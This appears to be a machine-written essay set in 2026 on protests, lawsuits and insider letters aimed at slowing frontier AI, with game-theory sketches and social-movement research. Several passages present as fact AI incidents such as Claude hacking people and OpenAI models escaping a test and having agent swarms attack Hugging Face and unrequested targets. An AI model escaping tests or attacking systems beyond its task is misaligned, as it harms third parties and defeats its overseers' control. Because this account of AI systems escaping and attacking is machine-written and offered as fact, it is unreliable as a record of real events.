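Two other examples are less well documented. Calvin noted that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked people, and later walked the letter back. A hostile post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, says that Anthropic stopped using severance terms that barred criticism of the company only after the public outcry over similar terms at OpenAI. If so, a campaign against one company changed the conduct of another. None of these concessions would have slowed the development of a model.

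### Why public shareholders have little power

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its share sale and another $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company's statement that it will put humanity first did not deter enough investors to stop the sale. Its value has fallen since its first day of trading, but the statement may not be the reason.

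Investors who agree with the statement can do little about it as shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission, appoints four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders effectively control the choice of the other three. Fortune reported in October that a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. A shareholder proposal for stricter safety testing would fail if the founders opposed it, even if every other shareholder voted for it.

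The same arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to take more risks. But the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests.

A public campaign could lead shareholders to sell, which could lower the company's share price. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, though the distribution is surely very uneven. If a campaign lowered the share price by 1%, the average holding would fall by about $440,000. This gives campaigners a way to get employees' attention, but a safety researcher who persuaded the company to delay a release might cause the same loss.

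Anthropic also faces pressure from people who think it talks about safety too much. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned in its investor filing that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules or worse treatment in government contracts. The company said it expects to keep speaking out, but each new attack from safety groups makes it less clear which allies it keeps by doing so.

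### Protests by PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI holds lawful demonstrations for an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development, whereas Stop AI blocks entrances. Police arrested three Stop AI members in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Someone from the San Francisco public defender's office later walked on stage during an event with Sam Altman to serve him a subpoena for their trial.

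The protests have been small. PauseAI says its largest, in London, drew 300 people. In March 2026, Michael Trazzi, the former hunger striker, organized a protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One of the protesters' demands was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

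That demand is much easier to meet than the unilateral pause Anthropic had just abandoned. Six months later, Amodei called for companies to pace frontier development, but no public evidence connects his call to the protest.

Stop AI's clearest effect on a company was unintended. In November 2025, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices because of an alleged threat from a person linked to the group. Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who tried to stop him from buying weapons. The group denounced him and warned the authorities and AI companies. OpenAI did change its conduct, but to protect its staff rather than to make its models safer.

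A more serious attack followed on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation.

Violence can do executives serious harm, but it does not help safety staff bargain for policy changes, because no adviser inside OpenAI could promise that a new testing policy would prevent the next attack. Violence may also make it harder for employees to talk with lawful critics, since a company that fears for its staff has good reason to keep strangers away from them.

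### The lawsuit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

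A court-ordered halt to research would cost AI companies far more than any protest, but they have to weigh that cost by its probability. As a hypothetical example, if a halt would cost a company $50 billion and its lawyers put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $50 million. At 1 in 20, it is $2.5 billion. A request to stop an entire industry's research is probably closer to the first case, at least until a judge shows some interest in it.

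The lawsuit could matter more for what it reveals. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents that outsiders now see only with a company's permission. It also names all five companies, so none can object that its rivals were left out. Each company would lose less by pausing if a court order bound all five.

The people suing AI companies cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, so candid insiders have helped the plaintiffs. The companies' lawyers may respond by advising executives to be less candid, which would deprive the public and safety staff of useful admissions.

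The table compares these campaigns, including what a company would have to do to satisfy each.

| Campaign | Cost it could impose | What would satisfy it | Documented change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about Fable 5's hidden safeguards | Lost trust among developers | Disclosure, for some critics | Anthropic made the safeguards visible |
| Statement against Anthropic | Weaker recruiting and reputation | Not specified | None known |
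| PauseAI and similar protests | Bad publicity, unease among staff | A pause, or a promise to join one | None known |
| Stop AI's blockades | Disruption, court appearances | An end to work on superintelligence | None known |
| Alleged threat by a person linked to Stop AI | Danger to staff, security costs | Unclear | OpenAI locked down its offices |
| Lawsuit against five developers | Legal fees, disclosure, a possible halt | An end to the most advanced development | None known |

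### Experiments on radical flanks

Protests that win nothing directly may still help moderates, who can look more reasonable by comparison. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. They gave everyone the same description of a moderate group but varied the description of a more radical group in the same movement. Participants identified more with the moderates and supported them more when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction, but not when the radicals merely had more extreme goals.

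This evidence suggests that Stop AI's blockades are more likely to help moderates than PauseAI's lawful demonstrations, even though both groups make radical demands. It also somewhat weakens the idea that the ban on superintelligence proposed in Britain made a committee's milder recommendations look attractive. However, a minister comparing two bills is in a different position from a person reading about two protest groups.

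Other experiments have had less consistent results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes two studies in which people read a fake newspaper article about a movement that was entirely nonviolent, entirely violent or mixed. In the first, with 485 participants, the article was about a British university that was cutting its sustainable catering, and a radical flank made people more willing to join or donate to the moderates. In the second, with 455 participants, the article was about an American campaign against fracking, and a radical flank reduced support for the radicals. People who already sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

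In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week. For a Social Change Lab study, YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased the most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007).

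Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The estimated association was slightly negative but could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.19). The protest may therefore have increased support for a moderate group without increasing support for its policies. The United Nations held its annual climate conference during the same weeks, which could explain some of the general rise in concern.

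In six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found a clearer disadvantage. Extreme protests made people identify less with the movement, even when they shared its politics. In an earlier survey, 114 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and the activists generally expected these tactics to increase public support, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

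Feinberg and Willer worked on both sets of experiments, which measured support for different groups. The first set found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movement that used them, whereas Simpson and his colleagues measured support for a separate moderate group. The findings seem to contradict each other, but both can be true if the public can tell the two groups apart.

All of these studies measured how members of the public felt about groups or policies, or what they said they would do. None included an executive who could accept or refuse a demand. Even a real change in opinion may cost a company very little. Suppose a company has 100 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year. If a protest turned 2.6% of them into supporters of a moderate campaign group, and 1% of those new supporters canceled, the company would lose 26,000 subscribers and about $6.2 million a year, a very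 small amount for a company that has just raised more than $100 billion.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

The positive effect depends on people seeing moderates and radicals as clearly distinct. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht doubts that they will in AI safety. He argues that the moderates and the new protest groups share funders, and that organizations that train safety researchers have begun to send people into movement-building too. Most of the public knows little about the field, so a visible protest may be the first thing that comes to mind when a legislator hears about AI safety. Opponents can then, in Leicht's view, blame a moderate think tank for the protesters' mistakes.

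Leicht also worries that organizing people will make the public's existing support look less genuine. He thinks 99 senators voted against the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed public opposition to it had arisen on its own. A senator cares less about 5,000 callers than about the many silent voters they seem to represent. If a well-funded group turns out to have recruited the callers, the senator can no longer infer much about other voters from their calls.

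A third problem is that useful AI policy keeps changing, while a mass movement needs a stable demand. Leicht points out that a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of human extinction. A movement focused on that risk therefore has no agreed reason to change course and may drift toward more popular causes. Leicht would prefer narrower groups that each represent a particular constituency, such as young people or artists.

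PauseAI replies that moderates already have good arguments but lack support from voters. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe a Belgian member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. They want policy groups to supply the proposals while PauseAI shows politicians that constituents care. Clumsy letters from voters would then do no harm, because voters would not be explaining the policy.

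If Bricmont would act only with both a proposal and public support, the two are complements. But she has not yet had the support she asked for, so nobody knows whether she would act if she did. Politicians can also easily turn a visitor down politely by agreeing and saying they regret that voters aren't ready.

Da Rui and Fournes accept that a movement could drift or turn against AI in general. They say PauseAI keeps to one demand for this reason and refuses to work with groups that it expects to encourage violence. They also say it has spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries since 2023. Spending this low suggests that the largest safety funders have mostly stayed away, which weakens Leicht's point about money in PauseAI's case.

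Other organizers think Leicht underestimates the danger of leaving the public alone. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that take part will shape the result. Transformer also argues that political organizing gives angry people a better outlet than attacking executives. The climate movement grew very large without a matching rise in violence against oil executives.

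The groups' relationships provide evidence for both sides. Stop AI has heckled a conference of effective altruists, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much AI safety work, and ControlAI criticizes the field's main funder at length. These disputes might help the public tell the factions apart if people followed them. But the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, in 2025 after clips emerged of him saying that people should burn down AI labs. He said he regretted the language. Eighteen months later, his name appeared with the center's and those of PauseAI's leaders on the statement against Anthropic, a connection that a hostile lobbyist could easily find.

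### A comparison with genetically modified crops

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops had far more success with companies than campaigners against AI have had. In the late 1990s, some of their protests in Europe were as small as those against AI companies. In one, a group dressed as superheroes took over a Monsanto headquarters. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Major supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their products in March 1998 and finished within about a year. The European Union then stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

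The supermarkets were an easier target than Monsanto because they could switch to ordinary soy and maize, and their customers got almost nothing from the GM versions except slightly lower prices. But people usually use AI models because they find them helpful. If they boycott one company, they are likely to switch to another, which moves revenue between companies without slowing the industry down.

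Consumers can put less pressure on AI companies over whether they build powerful models than over how they behave compared with rivals. Customers angry about OpenAI's Pentagon deal could punish it by switching to Anthropic, but they have no similar way to reward a company for pausing, because it would have no new model to sell them.

Investors also help AI companies withstand a boycott for longer. Worldwide sales of GM seeds were about $2.3 billion in 1999. Anthropic raised about 47 times that amount in November 2026, before adjusting for inflation. It could lose many customers over a dispute and still afford to train its next model.

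Consumer pressure alone was not enough even in the campaign against GM crops. Green parties were part of several European governments, and in June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to stop the other countries from approving them. This looks like outside pressure and inside allies reinforcing each other. But mad cow disease had already made Europeans suspicious of official assurances about food, so the campaigners may have needed less help from inside allies than it seems.

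Just as campaigners can put pressure on food producers through supermarkets, they may be able to put pressure on AI companies through businesses that buy AI models and fear liability for what the models do. These businesses have less reason than individual users to be loyal to a product, and they can ask for independent test results before signing a contract. Local opposition to data centers may be even more powerful, since a company can't train a model without somewhere to put its computers. But neighbors mostly want lower electricity bills and less noise, and a company could satisfy them without changing how it tests its models.

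## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. In September the heads of the largest companies also called for a slowdown. By early December several of them had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, but Congress had passed no law.

Insiders in the campaign used open letters and public essays, which people with good access to decision-makers usually have little need for. This makes it hard to tell who was pressuring whom.

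### From the July letter to the call for a slowdown

On July 28, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signers feared that once AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

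Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the staff were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They wanted the option in case it became necessary. Tools for slowing down might include ways to check how much computing power a rival company or country is using.

The published list has 1,171 names. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. The statement does not mention the Hugging Face attack. The organizers may have started collecting names before OpenAI disclosed the attack, since a week is a short time to recruit so many people at rival companies.

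In a September 4 statement, state legislators who had sponsored AI laws went further, calling on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The following week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could have world-ending consequences if it grew out of control. The warning went viral and alarm over AI surged, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). His resignation may have alarmed more people than the letter had, because signing a letter that one's employer endorses carries little risk, whereas Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to go public.

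David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that favor government controls. Coxon said he had acted on his own. If Sacks were right, this would be an example of an insider and outsiders working together, but it would not make the warning less accurate.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) borrowed the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and went further than they had. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

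He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

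Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they supported a coordinated slowdown.

### Washington's response

Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he allowed for some "guardrails" but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" he did not name.

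House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reported that Sacks told Amodei to "go ahead" and stop pretending that the companies needed anyone's permission. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

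Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than the companies did. In late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, criticized the bill in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

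- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility."

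The international effort that the employees had requested made less progress. During President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The executives' warnings also seem to have lost them goodwill. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October, people in Congress and the White House saw AI leaders as a political liability. An executive who alarms the public may find it harder to get a sympathetic hearing in private, even from officials who favor the industry.

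On November 30, after Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still opposed a pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

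The plan met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). That may be true of Washington, but not of Anthropic's main rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

### Whether the signers were pressing their employers

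In 2024, 37 of the AI company employees who supported California's SB 1047 worked for companies that opposed it. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. On the day it appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

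Both companies had also proposed federal rules in June, OpenAI first and Anthropic eight days later. Anthropic called for the government to test frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. In an essay released with the proposal, Amodei wrote that it was time to move from transparency to "more serious and binding regulation of AI." The employees' request for help in developing tools was milder than Amodei's call for regulation.

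Employees at Meta and Google may have gone further beyond their employers' positions. Meta declined to comment on the letter, and Google did not immediately respond. Four days earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in another public letter, which called for wider adoption of AI models that anyone can download and modify. Such models would make a slowdown harder to enforce, because a company cannot recall a model that others have copied. But Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, had recently proposed an international standards body, so his staff's position was not far from his.

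The signers also asked nothing of their employers. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, came closest. In a comment beside his signature, he said he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Schulman also wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge." A person may privately favor a slowdown and assume that competitors do not. Once people at every leading company have signed the same statement, each knows that the others know how many agree, so an executive risks less by speaking first. The statement may have made Amodei's call easier in this way. But he had signed it himself, so it is not evidence that his staff changed his mind.

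People who agree on a general request can still disagree seriously about particular decisions. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company loses little by endorsing tools that might one day slow everyone down, but it can lose much more by acting on an employee's warning about a model it is working on now.

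### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

The signers argued that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A simple game with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose there are two leading companies, and each one that slows down lowers the risk of a disaster by an amount worth $10 billion to both of them. A company that slows down alone also loses $30 billion of business to its rival. The table shows one company's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with both continuing.

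| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Company continues | 10 + 30 = 40 | 0 |

Each company is $20 billion better off continuing rather than slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and gain nothing, although each would gain $20 billion if both slowed down. A government could solve this with a penalty of more than $20 billion for continuing. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too small to change either company's choice.

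Verification is another solution. A company that secretly breaks an agreement gains $40 billion only if its rival keeps to it. If evaluators expose the breach quickly and the rival starts racing again, both end up near zero, less than the $20 billion they had. This helps explain why Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to making any promise about pace verifiable.

Companies may still need the government's permission to make the agreement. American antitrust law is especially strict about agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages. Sacks's advice to go ahead would not protect a company from those lawsuits. Saunders reports that members of Congress had already written the antitrust bill that the companies wanted, but House leaders scheduled a vote on data centers' power costs instead.

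Sacks was right that companies can do some things without permission. Anthropic invited evaluators in on its own, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Amodei describes another way to raise standards without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could work for evaluators or better testing, but it is less likely to work for a long delay, because a company that delayed would lose customers and perhaps its lead.

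Sacks's reply also gives reason to question how seriously the executives take their own warnings. If slowing down lowered a company's risk by $35 billion instead of $10 billion, the company would gain $5 billion by slowing down alone, even after losing $30 billion of business. An executive who expects a catastrophe and still won't slow down alone must think that doing so would barely reduce the risk, perhaps because a rival would soon build the same system. That may well be true when several companies are close together, but it is a weaker excuse for a company with a long lead.

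Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for one, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks a slowdown that gave them another year or two for this work could greatly reduce the danger.

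### Regulatory capture and corporate power

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which occurs when companies gain enough influence over regulation to make it serve their own interests. In October he had objected more specifically to a bill that he said Anthropic had drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his post. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

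Falling costs make it reasonable to worry that the threshold will eventually cover startups. If training with 10²⁵ operations cost $40 million today and the price halved every year, it would cost $5 million in three years, which many startups could afford. But the drafters could prevent this by raising the threshold over time or by exempting companies with low revenue, as California did for most of SB 53's duties.

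Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) expresses a broader suspicion that the companies want rules that protect their market position and keep out competitors. Large companies can bear fixed costs more easily. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on them, while a company with $100 million spends 10%. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, but a company in fourth place might reasonably object to an agreement that preserves the current ranking.

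The effect of the proposed 60- to 90-day wait would depend on who had to observe it. If the leading company were six months ahead and everyone waited 90 days, its lead would stay the same. If only the company with the strongest model had to wait, its lead would shrink to about three months, so a company that wanted only to protect its position would not choose that rule.

OpenAI's June proposal gives better grounds for the charge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the new rules would depend on. If Congress had adopted only the parts that were ready, companies would have gained protection from state laws before the federal safeguards existed.

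But a commercial motive does not make a proposal wrong. The state legislators who called for a pacing framework on September 4, before Amodei proposed something similar, had no AI models to protect.

Critics on the left have a different complaint. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that government-backed management of frontier AI could make a few companies "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules." This is a serious risk in Washington, where the federal institute that tests models has little money and would probably have to rely on the companies' own expertise. A larger public institute and independent evaluators with legal rights of access would reduce this risk.

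Neither would change who owns the technology or profits from it. The letter did not address those subjects, and it could hardly have attracted so many executives if it had. Its narrow request made broad agreement possible but left out the changes that would have cost the signers' employers the most.

### Concern, support for regulation and priority

Surveys show that American concern about AI rose quickly in 2023 and then stayed high. In December 2022, 38% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025.

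Support for regulation is also high, but pollsters have asked about it in such different ways that their results can't be combined into a trend. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of an American, German and Italian sample surveyed in late 2024 wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, most respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

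The share of Americans who named AI as a priority for the president and Congress more than doubled in nine months, but it was still only about a quarter of the share who named inflation and the cost of living. The polls were too far apart in time to show whether the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation or new data centers caused the increase.

Much of the attention was on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills rather than on losing control of AI. These were the worries Superville and Tang described when they called AI a major election-year issue. A politician can respond to them by making data centers pay more for power, which was the subject of the House vote that Saunders describes. That measure would not have slowed model development.

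People who want action may also do little to get it. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people and invited them to sign a petition about AI and automation. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The researchers also randomly assigned some people to read a statement from a fictitious politician. A pessimistic statement raised support for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points.

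Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI changes people's policy preferences but makes them less likely to mobilize. The survey used statements mainly about jobs and took place long before the Hugging Face attack, so the result may not hold for warnings about catastrophe. But it suggests that getting politicians to talk more about AI won't necessarily produce a movement.

### Why low and unstable attention matters

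Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies have the most influence on issues that get little attention from voters. In the several countries he compared, few voters cared about the rules on corporate takeovers, so politicians and journalists relied on managers' expertise, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. Managers had less success on executive pay, which angered the public.

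Frontier AI has all the features of quiet politics when the public is not paying attention. The subject is technical, and the companies hold much of the evidence and can afford to draft bills. OpenAI's June proposal, which is detailed on preemption and vaguer on safeguards, is what one would expect from Culpepper's argument. Public attention can make politicians less willing to accept such a draft, but it does not give them a better one.

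Anyone who has a proposal ready when attention rises has an advantage. Suppose the chance that a surge of attention is still under way halves every three months, and a bill can pass only during a surge. A group that has already drafted its bill and needs two more months has a 63% chance of finishing in time. A group that starts from nothing and needs eight months has a 16% chance. Preparation and attention are therefore complements in the strict sense, because a surge helps the prepared group about four times as much, and preparation achieves nothing without a surge.

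Neither side can easily plan for surges in public interest. Insiders may spend years on a proposal that nobody wants to read, and campaigners may recruit thousands of people just as the public loses interest. The strategies can also work against each other. If surges begin with visible failures, safety staff who prevent those failures also deprive campaigners of their best opportunities to build pressure for a law.

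### The surges of 2023 and 2026

AI had also drawn a surge of attention in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. But that July several companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and in the autumn President Biden issued an executive order on AI and Britain hosted an international AI summit.

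| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of ChatGPT, then the pause letter | Hugging Face attack, then Coxon's resignation |
| Duration | A little over seven months from the letter to the summit | Over four months by early December, and still under way |
| President | Biden, who was willing to regulate | Trump, who preferred self-policing |
| Law | Rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act | No federal law in the United States |
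| Institutions | British and American testing institutes; the companies' Frontier Model Forum | Hotline with China; British Cabinet committee on AI |
| Commitments | White House commitments; Anthropic's promise to pause | White House accord; access for embedded evaluators |
| Later reversals | Trump rescinded Biden's order; Anthropic dropped its promise | Too early to tell |

The dates in the table show when politicians and companies acted, so they are only a rough guide to how long the public paid attention. Pew's figures suggest that concern outlasted the political activity of 2023. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, so the surge influenced only the part on general-purpose models.

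The institutions created in 2023 have lasted better than the promises made that year. Britain's testing institute survived a change of government, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited its warning in November 2026 as one of his reasons for wanting an international agreement. The first surge had helped create an inside institution that was in place for the second. The American institute also survived, but its budget was small and the US president had little interest in its recommendations.

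The comparison suggests that a surge and a finished proposal are not enough if the decision-maker dislikes the proposal. In September 2026, Congress had an antitrust bill available, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published plans for federal rules. Trump chose a voluntary accord instead. The accord was also quick to prepare, since it did not have to pass either house and included only terms the companies were willing to sign.

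### Which steps outside pressure plausibly caused

Two outside AI policy nonprofits supported the employees who organized the July letter, according to Scott. But there is no sign that a public campaign pushed the employees into signing, and the risks they described came from their own work.

Amodei's September call came within days of Coxon's resignation, but outside pressure probably mattered less than that timing suggests. His essay included a three-step plan and a commitment to admit evaluators, and Anthropic is unlikely to have settled both in less than a week. He had also signed the employees' letter in July. Public alarm may have affected when he published, and probably made it easier for Altman, Musk and Hassabis to agree with him the same day.

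METR had a clearer influence. Amodei relied on its investigation when he described how the agents attacked Hugging Face. In this case outsiders gave an executive useful information, though they had needed an insider's help to get it.

The White House accord is the step that outside pressure most plausibly caused. On September 13, Trump dismissed the warnings, saying that what they described "won't happen." Sixteen days later, he met with the companies and signed a document about controls on their models. The alarm had continued in between, and an election was approaching. He probably would not have acted in September if nobody had been worried.

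The pressure seems to have had much less effect on the accord's contents. Speaker Johnson already wanted Trump to meet the heads of the companies on September 13, and the administration had preferred self-policing all along. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's provision on outside evaluators resembles Amodei's first step, but the accord omits his second, limits on the rate of progress. Public alarm may therefore have helped insiders win the request that companies could most easily accept.

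OpenAI's decision to postpone selling shares to the public is harder to explain. On the day of the accord, Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions," Basu reported. Public alarm could have influenced the decision, but it was also a poor time to face investors' questions about the hacking. OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not mean it was short of money to build its next model.

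Amodei had asked for binding regulation in June, and according to Sacks, a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress by mid-October, so Amodei's November plan cannot have originated with the midterm elections or the statement against Anthropic. The election did change who might adopt the plan. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a law and will control both houses from January.

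*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need either many Republican votes or a bill that Trump is willing to sign. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this to favor light regulation. Anthropic already has a draft to offer Democrats, and if public attention fades before negotiations begin, they will have less reason to ask for anything stronger.
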